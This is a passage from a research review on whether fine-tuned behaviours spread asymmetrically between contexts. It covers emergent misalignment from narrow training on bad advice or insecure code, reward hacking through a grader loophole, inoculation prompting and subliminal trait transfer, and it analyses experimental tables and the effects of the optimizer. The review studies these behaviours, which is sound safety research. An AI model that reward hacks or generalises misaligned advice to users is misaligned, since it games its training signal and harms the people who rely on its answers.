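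They tested this in an artificial world, where they controlled everything the model saw. Each input is a sequence of "steps", which stand in for ideas. The topic determines which steps occur and which tend to follow which, and the task determines which steps the model should return. Every task has two valid answers, type A and type B, such as the last step or the first. They trained a small model from scratch on both types, fine-tuned it to prefer type A everywhere, and then trained it for only ten updates to prefer type B in one task and one topic. Type B represents misalignment, although neither type is worse than the other.

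Across six tasks, the switch spread much further to other topics when the model had been more accurate at the task beforehand. A well-learned task might also be easier to switch in the training topic, so the wider spread could reflect a stronger effect there. Askin and colleagues therefore divided the spread by the effect in the training topic. The relationship between prior accuracy and spread weakened but remained.

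What the model saw in pretraining also changed how broad a source was. In a larger artificial world, the share of second-kind answers in pretraining was varied from 32.5% to 100%. Across that range, the average rate in other contexts stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest task but rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest. As a fraction of the rate in the trained context, it stayed around 30% for the easiest task and rose from 20% to 37% for the hardest. By this relative measure, the easiest task was the broader source at the low end of the range and the hardest task was broader at the high end. If this holds in real models, a context's breadth depends partly on the model's pretraining.

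Ordinary chat models show large differences between source tasks, but mastery doesn't obviously explain them. Askin and colleagues narrowly trained Llama models to give bad answers and averaged their misalignment over all 12 combinations of topic and task. The average was 69.4% when the training task was tutoring, 59.6% for advice, 56.7% for critique and only 22.7% for summarization. The source topic mattered much less. They also report averages by topic for the OLMo models, and these ranged only from 45.5% for sports to 47.9% for finance.

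This is some of the best evidence that source breadth varies for misalignment. But chat models are good at summarizing, so if mastery were the main cause, summarization should have been a broad source. Weak training more likely explains why it wasn't. A bad summary usually does harm by omitting a caveat, which is milder than telling someone to stop taking medication. To collect enough bad summaries, the researchers had to accept answers that scored below 40 out of 100 for alignment, while the limit for other tasks was 30. Their test then counted only answers below 30 as misaligned, so a model could have imitated some of its training summaries perfectly and still passed.

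### How much the prompt leaves to learn

A training context can also spread a behavior less widely because its prompt already produces that behavior. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea, with developers asking for an unwanted trait during training and removing the request afterwards. For example, if the training data are in Spanish but the developer doesn't want a model that always speaks Spanish, the training prompt might say that the model always speaks Spanish.

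Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inoculation Prompting* that this could work because the request narrows the gap between what the model already does and what the examples show, so training puts less pressure on the model to acquire the trait in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in another 2025 paper whose title begins the same way, use this idea to predict that the more strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted trait before training, the less of it should remain after training when the prompt is removed.

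This explains narrow sources clearly but explains direction less clearly. Suppose the model already used proverbs in 80% of its answers under the pirate prompt. Training under that prompt could add at most 20 points there and would probably add little elsewhere, so the pirate would be a narrow source. But training the plain assistant could also raise the pirate's rate by at most 20 points, so the pirate would be an unreceptive target too, and the two effects would partly cancel in D. Comparing final rates instead of changes would hide this, because the pirate's rate would end near 100% whichever context was trained.

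The same mechanism could explain part of the correlation with persona distance. Zhao and colleagues' list of prompts includes three that explicitly ask for one of the behaviors, for example by telling the model to keep its reasoning short. They excluded such prompts as targets, but if one is used as a source, the behavior could spread less because the prompt already asks for it and leaves the model little to learn, whatever the prompt's persona.

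Their reinforcement learning experiment directly compared training under the programmer prompt with training under a prompt that described the loophole in the grader and permitted the model to use it. After training under the second prompt, reward hacking rates were between 23.3% and 45.1% under the four test prompts, 7 to 19 percentage points lower than after training under the programmer prompt. The lower rates fit the inoculation account, but the differences are modest and the results varied a great deal between runs.

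*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a post that replicates and extends seven earlier setups, argues that part of the effect occurs because any fixed text in training can become a condition for the behavior, regardless of its content. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, weakened the spread of at least some traits in five of the seven setups. When the experimenters instead worded the inoculation prompt in thousands of different ways, so that no fixed text remained, the traits usually spread again, including the unwanted ones.

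The evidence is mixed. When the training data taught a model to write in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more. Another setup was inconclusive, and each result comes from a single training run. Still, one finding is hard to explain with the persona account. Models trained on insecure code or reward hacking under Qwen's standard system prompt were less misaligned when tested under "You are a helpful assistant" than models trained under the latter prompt. Both prompts describe an ordinary assistant, so if the persona account were right, training under either should have spread easily to the other.

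If a behavior is confined to a fixed text, that also doesn't obviously explain why it would spread more in one direction than the other, because the difference between a training prompt and a test prompt is the same whichever one was used for training. For an asymmetry to arise, one of the prompts must already bring out the trait or be closer to whatever the contexts share.

### Training on health alone

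Some training contexts also spread good behavior widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model on 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data and 5% health conversations, in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. They compared it with a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

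Training on the health conversations improved results on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Results on one evaluation became significantly worse.

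They also came close to testing the reverse by training a model on beneficial behavior in other topics, with all health and science conversations removed. The model improved on health evaluations. But its training covered many topics, and the evaluations in the two directions measured different things, so D can't be calculated from the two results. They also didn't train on law alone or education alone, which would show whether training on health spreads behavior unusually widely.

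Another of their controls suggests that the breadth depended partly on what was rewarded, not only on the training context. They used the same conversations from the full set of topics but rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas the original reward had improved seven of them. A fixed breadth b(A) for each context cannot explain this difference, because training on the same conversations spread behavior widely or hardly at all depending on what the model learned from them.

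### Easy and hard problems

Difficulty might also make a training context broad, and researchers have disagreed about whether easy or hard problems spread more. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that the hardest problems gave the largest gains in reinforcement learning. They reasoned that a model has little to learn from problems it already solves, which resembles the argument about inoculation. However, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, switching to harder mathematics problems raised scores on two mathematics competitions by about six points but risked lowering scores on easier tasks in other subjects.

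Training on easy problems seems to help only to a limited extent with hard ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on the two lowest levels of mathematics problems helped with the third level, but accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3%. In *POPE* (2026), a model trained on 256 easy and 256 hard problems at first improved faster on the hard problems than a model trained on the hard ones alone, but then leveled off below it. The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small planning problems helped with larger ones under every method tried except plain supervised fine-tuning.

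Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran the full test in both directions. They measured difficulty from the past results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the model and β is the difficulty of the question. A model has an even chance when the two are equal. They sorted each of six benchmarks into ten levels, fine-tuned a model on one level at a time, and tested it on all the others.

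Gains from training on the easiest or hardest questions did not spread widely. Gains were largest at neighboring difficulty levels and shrank as the gap grew, and when the gap was large, training sometimes made models worse than before. On one set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. The pattern was similar across seven models from the Qwen and Llama families.

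Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they relied on human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. These measures mostly have little relation to how hard a question is for a language model, so a training set labeled easy could have contained many questions that were hard for the model. But Kordi and colleagues used only supervised training, so their results don't directly contradict the finding that hard problems are most useful in reinforcement learning.

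In another experiment, *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) keeps the problems the same and changes only their format, rewriting ones that a model couldn't solve into easier forms with the same answers. After training on multiple-choice versions with four options, the model solved 11.1% of the original problems. It solved 15.5% after training on versions with ten options, and 18.9% after training on fill-in-the-blank versions. Training on the fill-in format might spread more widely in general, but that format is also the most similar to the original open-ended problems. Because the experiment tested only one target format, it doesn't show which explains the higher score.

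## The view that direction depends on the particular pair

Some pairs of contexts may have a direction of their own, which no list of good sources and easy targets would reveal. To allow for this, the transfer from A to B needs an extra term:

T(A,B) = m + b(A) + r(B) + p(A,B).

Here m is the overall average, b(A) and r(B) measure how far A's breadth and B's receptivity lie above or below average, and p(A,B) is the pair-specific effect. Subtracting T(B,A) gives

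D(A,B) = [b(A) − b(B)] + [r(B) − r(A)] + [p(A,B) − p(B,A)].

Some pair-specific effects, such as resemblance, are equal in both directions, so they cancel in the last bracket. The pair affects the direction of spread only if p(A,B) and p(B,A) differ. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from task skills.

### Reversals between separate datasets

Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign that direction depends on the pair in *TaskWeb*, using models much smaller than today's. They ran about 25,000 transfer experiments on 22 language tasks. In each, they trained a model on a source task, then on 1,000 examples of a target task, and compared its score with that of a model trained only on those 1,000 examples. Of the 210 pairs with results in both directions, 113 had transfer that helped in one direction and hurt in the other, while the remaining 97 had effects of the same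 sign.

That count probably exaggerates the reversals, because it gives effects near zero the same weight as large ones, and the sign of an effect near zero is nearly random. Kim and colleagues also found a pattern that fits per-context scores well. When A helped B and B helped C, A also helped C in 88% of cases where both effects were at least slightly positive, and in 97% where both were larger. Breadth and receptivity could produce this pattern without pair-specific effects, since a task that helps one other task is more likely to be a good source in general, and a task that gains from one is more likely to be an easy target.

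*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* reports reversals in a more recent model, the small Llama. Training on code raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 9.40 points, while training on mathematics lowered accuracy on code by 1.05 points. (The mathematics problems in training came from a different dataset than those in the test.)

Reversals also occurred between datasets that look alike. Two of the datasets involve judging sentiment in product reviews, one from Amazon and the other from the Indian retailer Flipkart. Training on Flipkart reviews raised accuracy on Amazon reviews by 6.90 points, but training on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on Flipkart reviews by 23.60 points. Training on IMDB film reviews raised accuracy on Flipkart reviews by 22.00 points, so Flipkart isn't a difficult target in general. Training on Flipkart reviews raised accuracy on IMDB reviews by a similar amount,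 25.70 points.

The labels are a likely reason. The Amazon data has five equally common star ratings, while the Flipkart data has three labels and 81.2% of its reviews are positive. A model trained to use five ratings equally often is poorly suited to a test where most answers are the same. Label balance also matters for IMDB. Raising the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data to half lowered accuracy on IMDB from 77.15% to 57.80%.

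Training on Amazon reviews seems to hurt performance on Flipkart reviews, but the size of the drop varies a lot between experiments. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 15.85% on Flipkart, lower than the 39.95% used to calculate the loss of 23.60 points.

The researchers measured how similar the datasets were in meaning and style, and found that similarity predicted transfer poorly. A set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another closely resembled the mathematics training set, yet training on it barely changed performance on grade-school mathematics. Flipkart reviews had little in common with mathematics in style, but training on them raised accuracy from 9.78% to 14.59%.

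These datasets differ in subject, wording, length and labels as well as in task, so a reversal between two of them might come mostly from those other differences.

### Eight tasks from one set of papers

Siboni and Rostami removed much of this difference by making all their tasks from the same set of papers. GPT-5-mini turned passages from 110 papers on how the brain controls movement into questions and answers of eight types. Four types have fixed answers: filling in a blank, matching terms to definitions, and multiple choice with either one or several correct options. In the other four, the model has to write a definition, a causal explanation, a critique of a study's methods, or an answer to a multi-hop question, which requires combining two pieces of evidence. The training questions came from the 88 oldest papers and the test questions from the 22 newest. The passages used for the different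 types overlapped only partly, so their content was similar but not identical.

The researchers trained on mixtures of task types. Each mixture had 6,000 examples, split equally among one to six types, and never included the target. A mixture of two types had 3,000 examples of each, and adding a third cut each share to 2,000. On each model they used 94 different mixtures, then fitted an equation for every target task T:

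accuracy on T = μ + Σ β(S→T) · z(S) + error.

The sum runs over the seven possible sources. The value z(S) is 1 if the mixture contains source S and 0 if it doesn't, so β(S→T) is the estimated change in accuracy on T from including S. Eight targets with seven sources each give 56 effects, one in each direction for 28 pairs.

Siboni and Rostami report each effect relative to an average source. Suppose including three sources changed a target's accuracy by 6, 3 and 0 points. The average is 3, so the reported effects would be +3, 0 and −3. The last source does no harm in itself, but it takes up budget that a better source could have used. They subtract the average because the size of a mixture is the number of sources in it. If accuracy rises as mixtures grow, the data can't show whether larger mixtures are better in themselves or whether the average source helps, but the differences between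 sources are the same either way.

This subtraction makes the average effect on every target zero, so it also removes differences in receptivity from the results. Any remaining asymmetry must come from the sources, from particular pairs, or from some targets reacting more strongly than others to whatever is in the mixture.

A good deal of asymmetry remains. Swapping the rows and columns of the table of effects puts the effect of A on B where the effect of B on A was. If transfer were symmetric, the swapped table would correlate with the original at 1. The correlation was 0.30 for Qwen3-32B and 0.29 for Mistral-24B.

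Random error would lower these correlations even if transfer were symmetric, so Siboni and Rostami also compared the two directions within each pair. The directions differed clearly (the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero) in 14 of the 28 pairs on Qwen and 13 on Mistral. In 3 pairs on Qwen and 4 on Mistral, the effect was clearly positive in one direction and clearly negative in the other. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen with abstracts about cancer immunotherapy, 9 pairs differed clearly and none had clearly opposite effects, but that test had only about a tenth as many questions.

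On Qwen, the asymmetry is concentrated among the tasks with written answers. All six pairs of these tasks are among the 14 pairs with clear differences, and five of the other eight pairs differ by less than one percentage point. The table gives the effects in percentage points, relative to an average source.

| Trained on ↓, tested on → | Causal explanations | Multi-hop questions | Definitions | Critiques |
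|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | – | +2.55 | −2.25 | +3.11 |
| Multi-hop questions | +10.71 | – | −1.24 | −3.85 |
| Definitions | +2.49 | +5.27 | – | +2.33 |
| Critiques | −2.37 | −9.72 | +0.69 | – |

Multi-hop questions were the best of all seven sources for causal explanations and the worst for critiques. Calling them a good or bad source overall would therefore be badly wrong for one of these targets. Critiques were by far the worst source for multi-hop questions but slightly better than average for definitions.

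The equation assumes that each source has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture. This is only roughly true, but the equation still predicts results fairly well. When Siboni and Rostami left out one mixture at a time and predicted its result from the others, the equation accounted for about three quarters of the variation within each target on both models. Allowing each pair of sources to interact raised this to about 84%. The same effects also predicted results for new mixtures before the researchers trained on them.

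### Definitions and multi-hop questions

Replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.27 points, while replacing it with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.24 points, a difference of 6.51 points between the two directions.

The effects have opposite signs even without the subtraction. Including definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by about 5.1 points, and including multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.92 points.

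Most of the 6.51-point difference between the two directions is specific to this pair, rather than a result of definitions being a better source for every target. Averaged over all seven targets, the effect of definitions is +1.57 points and that of multi-hop questions is +1.02. Since every target's receptivity is zero after the subtraction, these averages predict a difference of only about half a point. The average for multi-hop questions depends heavily on their large effect on causal explanations, but leaving causal explanations out raises the prediction only to about two points.

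Training on definitions might help with multi-hop questions because a model can combine two facts about a brain region more easily if it has learned what the region is. It is less obvious why training on multi-hop questions would make definitions worse, and Siboni and Rostami leave open what makes one task interfere with another.

The negative effect comes from comparing mixtures with one another under a fixed budget, so it doesn't establish that a model trained only on multi-hop questions would define terms worse than it did before training. Mixtures with fewer sources also contain more examples of each, so the effect of a source is partly confounded with the number of examples from it. This pair met the strict test for opposite signs only on Qwen, although two other pairs (causal explanations with critiques, and causal explanations with definitions) met it on both models.

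A similarity score gives each pair one number, so it can't represent a pair like this. The best single estimate for definitions and multi-hop questions is the midpoint of the two effects, about +2.0 points. That estimate is off by about 3.3 points in each direction and has the wrong sign in one of them.

Similarity also fails to separate helpful sources from harmful ones. Siboni and Rostami converted samples of each task into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and chose the sources closest to the target. When the target was critiques, this method selected multi-hop questions, the most harmful source, for both models. Accuracy was 8.1 points lower on Qwen and 7.5 points lower on Mistral than when the same number of sources were chosen by their measured effects. Each comparison used one training run per mixture, but the gaps are large.

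### Tasks and topics in misalignment

There is strong evidence that the spread of misalignment depends on the pair of contexts, but most of it concerns how much misalignment spreads rather than in which direction. Using a grid of three topics and four tasks, Askin and colleagues found that changing the task reduced misalignment more than changing the topic did. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice would usually also give bad advice about finance or sports. The pattern held in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

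Advice and tutoring were an exception, since misalignment spread strongly between them in both directions. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both tasks let the model tell the user directly what to do, whereas a critique or summary has to deal with a text the user supplied.

The same pattern appeared in the artificial world, where type B answers represent misalignment. Training a model to give these answers in one task and one topic raised the rate of these answers in that task by 84 to 93 points in all five topics, including one with almost nothing in common with the training topic. In other tasks, the increase ranged from almost nothing to 78 points and was largest in a task that, like the trained one, required counting how often each step occurred.

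### Advice and code

The format of the training data can also separate contexts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote training data from one format to another while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a coding exercise in which a function returned the same advice. They tested the models on general chat questions. Training on advice produced more misalignment than training on the same content as code, and changing the format lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average.

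They also compared what the training had changed inside the models. For each fine-tuned model, they extracted a misalignment direction, which is the average difference between its hidden states for misaligned and aligned answers. (Here, "direction" means a pattern in the hidden states, not which way a behavior spreads.) They compared these patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

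| Model family | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Medical advice had more in common with chat about unpopular tastes than with its own content rewritten as code. An experiment on the Olmo model suggests that such differences affect behavior. Removing the medical model's own pattern from its hidden states lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's pattern raised the rate to 15.28%. This is one pairing on one model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all narrow training produces the same general misalignment.

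Li and colleagues also found that resemblance predicted where misalignment would appear. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's hidden states. After fine-tuning, closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker. For the datasets of medical, financial and sports advice, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to answer harmfully. Open-endedness didn't explain the result for insecure code.

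None of these comparisons can determine a direction of spread, because sharing a task or a format is symmetric. Li and colleagues tested their models on chat prompts and did not measure how far misalignment spreads from advice to coding tasks, so they cannot compare that with its spread from code to chat.

Resemblance could still affect the size of an asymmetry that has some other cause. Suppose that it multiplies breadth and receptivity instead of being added to them, so that T(A,B) = s(A,B) · b(A) · r(B), where s is a symmetric similarity score. Then

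D(A,B) = s(A,B) · [b(A)r(B) − b(B)r(A)].

Doubling the similarity would double the gap between the two directions. But as long as similarity is positive, the sign of the gap would depend only on the per-context scores.

### Both directions in misalignment

Askin and colleagues published figures that allow a direct comparison of the two directions. The figures come from the experiment in which a Qwen student model learned to imitate a misaligned teacher. The table gives the student's final percentage of misaligned answers.

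| Teacher misaligned in ↓, student tested in → | Finance tutoring | Medical tutoring | Sports summarization | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance tutoring | 61.3 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 |
| Medical tutoring | 45.2 | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 |
| Sports summarization | 10.5 | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 |
| Medical advice | 28.0 | 44.2 | 4.5 | 87.5 |

The two tutoring contexts share a task, and misalignment spread between them at similar rates, 45.2% one way and 53.0% the other. Medical tutoring and medical advice share a topic, but their rates differ much more, with 74.8% from tutoring to advice and 44.2% from advice to tutoring. These are final rates rather than increases, so differences that existed before training could account for a little of the gap.

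Some of the variation is specific to particular pairs. Misalignment in medical advice spread far more to medical tutoring than to sports summarization, while misalignment in finance tutoring spread to both at fairly similar rates. But all six asymmetries fit a single ranking, the order of the table's rows, with misalignment spreading more from each context to the ones below it than in the other direction. Per-context scores would produce such a ranking, but the evidence is weak because four contexts would fall into some consistent order by chance three times in eight.

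Medical advice comes last in the ranking, as its apparently large EM surface would predict.

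## The view that unequal training and measurement produce much of the asymmetry

Several research teams warn that how they trained and measured could account for part of the asymmetry in their results, though none offers this as a complete explanation. Algebra supports this warning, because in the simplest kind of training, the effect of a small enough step spreads equally in both directions.

### One small step

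A model's loss in a context measures how far it is from producing the example answers there, and training lowers it. The gradient g_A lists how quickly the loss in context A rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters θ a small distance against the gradient:

θ′ = θ − η g_A,

where η is the step size. If the step is small, the loss in context B changes by

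L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η⟨g_A, g_B⟩.

The inner product ⟨g_A, g_B⟩ is the sum of the products of the two gradients at each parameter, so it stays the same when A and B are swapped. A small step on A therefore lowers the loss in B by as much as a step of the same size on B lowers the loss in A. If transfer were measured as the fall in loss after one such step, D would be zero for every pair of contexts.

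Take an invented model with only two parameters, and let g_A = (3, −1) and g_B = (1, 2).

| Training step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step on A | −10η | −η |
| Plain step on B | −η | −5η |
| First Adam step on A | −4η | +η |
| First Adam step on B | −2η | −3η |

With plain gradient steps, training on either context lowers the other's loss by η. Adam, the optimizer most researchers use to fine-tune language models, breaks this symmetry because it rescales the step for each parameter separately. As Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Adam's first step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount. The change in B's loss is then −η⟨sign(g_A), g_B⟩, which generally differs from the change in A's loss when training on B. In the example, training on A now raises B's loss,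 although training on B still lowers A's.

### Equal steps or equal results

The plain steps in the table also show why it is hard to give two contexts the same amount of training. A step on A lowers A's loss by 10η, but a step on B lowers B's loss by only 5η. A researcher who takes one step on each finds no asymmetry. One who trains until both losses have fallen equally needs two steps on B for each step on A, and so finds twice as much transfer from B to A as from A to B.

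A geometric account of fine-tuning makes the same point more generally. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, study how changing a model's outputs on a few examples changes its outputs elsewhere. For training with a squared loss, they prove a lower bound of roughly this form:

spillover into B ≥ c · γ(A,B)² · (size of the change in A)².

Here c is a constant that depends on how well-behaved the model is. The overlap γ(A,B) measures the minimum change in B's outputs when the parameters move in the directions that training on A uses. Training on B uses different directions and affects different outputs, so γ(B,A) can differ from γ(A,B).

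For a linear model with one example in each context, let J_a and J_b be the gradients of the model's output on the two examples. Training that changes the first output by r changes the second by r⟨J_a, J_b⟩/‖J_a‖². In the reverse direction, the divisor is ‖J_b‖². The context whose output responds more weakly to parameter changes needs a larger parameter change to reach the same result. That larger change also affects the other context more, so the first context would look like a broad source only because it was hard to train.

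Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on linear and simple non-linear models, and the bound weakens as the number of training examples grows. The bound therefore can't predict how far a language model's behaviors will spread after thousands of examples. The result does show that keeping the parameters close to their starting values isn't enough to prevent spillover.

### Longer training

The symmetry of plain steps holds only while the gradients stay roughly constant. A larger step on A adds a second term to the change in B's loss, ½η²⟨g_A, H_B g_A⟩, where H_B is the curvature of B's loss (how its gradient changes as the parameters move). The corresponding term for a step on B contains A's curvature and B's gradient, so the two terms can differ.

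Nadaf found that the effect of the first training step on a set of test questions predicted which questions would move most over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But the total weight changes in three fully trained misaligned models pointed toward misaligned answers five to seven times more weakly than a first step on insecure code did.

An asymmetry can reverse during training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. It compares how strongly a fondness for dogs transfers in each direction between pairs of models, from 625 to 25,000 training steps. The stronger direction often stayed the same throughout, but in one pair it switched between 6,250 and 12,500 steps, and the gap then grew. Transfer between contexts, rather than models,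 could also appear stronger in one direction only because of when training stopped, if the transfer matrix is measured at a single stopping point.

### Thresholds, floors and the target's own loss

The algebra gives symmetry only when the quantity measured in a context is the loss that training there would lower. Few studies report that loss. Most report accuracy or the share of answers that a judge considers harmful.

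Thresholds can make the mismatch severe. Suppose training in either context lowers the alignment scores of answers in the other by 20 points out of 100. If answers score 45 in A and 90 in B before training, they fall to 25 and 70. Under the common rule that a score below 30 counts as misaligned, the misalignment rate rises from 0% to 100% in A and stays at 0% in B. Nadaf adds that the judge model in his experiments used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

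Tests can miss harm from fine-tuning when a model's accuracy is already close to zero. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, trained five models on sets of mathematics problems and tested them on related sets. Training on the same topic with a different solution method lowered a Qwen model's accuracy by 6.3 points on average. The other four models showed no such loss, but their accuracy had started between 0% and 4%, so it could hardly fall.

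Some measures of transfer build in an asymmetry by dividing by the target's own loss. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, wanted to know which tasks a single network should learn together. They let one task's gradient update the parameters that all the tasks share, then checked how another task's loss changed. Their affinity from A to B is

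Z(A→B) = 1 − L_B(after the step on A) / L_B(before it).

For a small plain gradient step, the affinity from A to B is about η⟨g_A, g_B⟩/L_B. If A's loss starts four times as high as B's, the affinity from A to B is four times the affinity from B to A, even though each step lowers the other task's loss by the same amount. This measure is reasonable for a developer who cares about proportional improvement, but the difference is not evidence that A is a broader source than B.

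### How much each source taught the model

The number of training examples is a poor measure of dose. Askin and colleagues trained student models to imitate the answers of misaligned Llama teachers, after filtering out visibly harmful answers. Students trained on 1,200 answers to general prompts had an average misalignment rate of 71.5%, compared with 31.8% for students trained on 7,500 answers to mathematics problems. The teachers were the same, but their misalignment probably had fewer chances to show in solutions to mathematics problems.

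The number of training examples per source is also a concern in Siboni and Rostami's experiments, because it fell as the mixture grew. They acknowledge that no run held it fixed.

This matters less for direction because sources in the same mixture always had equal shares, so the example counts don't obviously favor one member of a pair. Also, when Siboni and Rostami added each source's share to their equation, the proportion of variation it explained in new mixtures fell slightly, from 76.8% to 74.4% on Qwen and from 74.6% to 70.2% on Mistral. How much the model learned from each example remains uncontrolled, and it could easily differ between a short definition and a long critique.

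The mathematics experiments come closer to a fair comparison of two directions. Goudarzi and colleagues sorted 2,000 problems by topic (probability or combinatorics) and by solution method (invariants or double counting). An invariant is a quantity that stays constant while other things change, and double counting means counting the same collection in two ways. Each training run used 450 problems from one of the four combinations.

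Training Qwen on probability problems about invariants raised its accuracy on combinatorics problems about invariants from 28.8% to 50.8%. Training it on the combinatorics problems raised its accuracy on the probability problems from 28.4% to 37.3%. The gains were 22.0 and 8.9 points, a difference (D) of 13.1 points. Both directions used the same number of examples and started from almost equal accuracy, so neither training set size nor room to improve can explain the difference. The model could still have learned more from each probability problem, or the combinatorics problems could have been easier to improve on.

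The study's main comparison has a related problem. For each target, Goudarzi and colleagues compared training on the same method in another topic with training on another method in the same topic. Training on the same method was better by 10.8 points on average. Among targets in probability, the advantage was 12.0 points for those that used invariants and 5.6 for those that used double counting. This difference may not mean that methods involving invariants carry over between topics especially well.

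But a difference in source quality would produce the same numbers. Suppose that sharing a method adds 8.8 points for either target, and that training on invariants adds 3.2 points more than training on double counting, whatever the target. The source that shares the target's method then has an advantage of 8.8 + 3.2 = 12.0 points when the target uses invariants, but 8.8 − 3.2 = 5.6 points when the target uses double counting, because the invariants source still gets its extra 3.2 points. The individual results fit both this explanation and a real difference between pairs, and Goudarzi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their overall average is safer, because every source appears once as the one that shares the target's method and once as the one that doesn't, so its general quality cancels out.

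The experiment also varied the amount of training, with one run per setting. As the number of examples rose from 150 to 450, the average gain from sharing a method grew from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from sharing only a topic stayed near 2. The gap between two equally trained sources therefore depended on how much training both received. Larger sets also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

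### Tutoring and summaries

Researchers often try to correct for unequal conditions by dividing, and the result can depend heavily on the divisor. In Askin and colleagues' Qwen student models, misalignment spread from medical tutoring to sports summaries at a rate of 25.8%, about three times the 8.5% rate in the reverse direction.

The students also differed in how much of the behavior they learned in the source context itself. The rate was 65.2% for medical tutoring but only 24.5% for sports summaries. Dividing by the source's own rate gives

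25.8 / 65.2 = 0.40 and 8.5 / 24.5 = 0.35,

and the asymmetry nearly disappears. This division assumes that spread is proportional to dose, so that doubling the misalignment in the source would double it in the target. It fails if spread levels off early, as Nadaf found when training on one topic at a time, or if it begins only after the behavior is well established.

Dividing by the target's own rate gives

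25.8 / 24.5 = 1.05 and 8.5 / 65.2 = 0.13,

and the threefold gap becomes eightfold. The assumption here is that training directly in a context shows how much misalignment its test can reveal. Sports summaries break it, because the student was slightly more misaligned there after learning from the medical tutor than after learning from the teacher misaligned in sports summaries. The low rate of 24.5% may partly reflect the milder answers that the researchers had to accept as training data for summaries.

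The closeness of 0.40 and 0.35 is also fragile. Transfer is a change from a starting rate, so that rate should be subtracted from each figure before dividing. Askin and colleagues report an average starting rate of 6.7% for a Llama model. If the Qwen model had started at even 4% in both contexts, the two ratios would be 0.36 and 0.22. Changing which misaligned model wrote the training answers, while keeping the same teachers, changes the ratios to 0.43 and 0.26.

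The same calculation is possible for all six pairs of the four contexts in that experiment. Each cell of the table gives the figure for spread from the first context to the second, followed by the figure for the reverse.

| Pair | Misaligned answers (%) | Divided by source's own rate | Divided by target's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring, sports summaries | 25.8 / 8.5 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 1.05 / 0.13 |
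| Finance tutoring, medical tutoring | 53.0 / 45.2 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Finance tutoring, sports summaries | 42.0 / 10.5 | 0.69 / 0.43 | 1.71 / 0.17 |
| Finance tutoring, medical advice | 56.8 / 28.0 | 0.93 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.46 |
| Medical tutoring, medical advice | 74.8 / 44.2 | 1.15 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.68 |
| Sports summaries, medical advice | 22.2 / 4.5 | 0.91 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.18 |

Neither division makes every pair symmetric. Dividing by the source's rate almost equalizes medical tutoring and sports summaries, but it widens the gap between sports summaries and medical advice from about five times to about eighteen. Dividing by the target's rate widens the first gap and narrows the second. So neither unequal doses nor unequal room in the tests can alone explain all six asymmetries. Neither division reverses the direction of any pair, which suggests that the direction of spread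 is more reliable here than its size. Some gaps are small enough that different starting rates could close them.

### Finance and medicine

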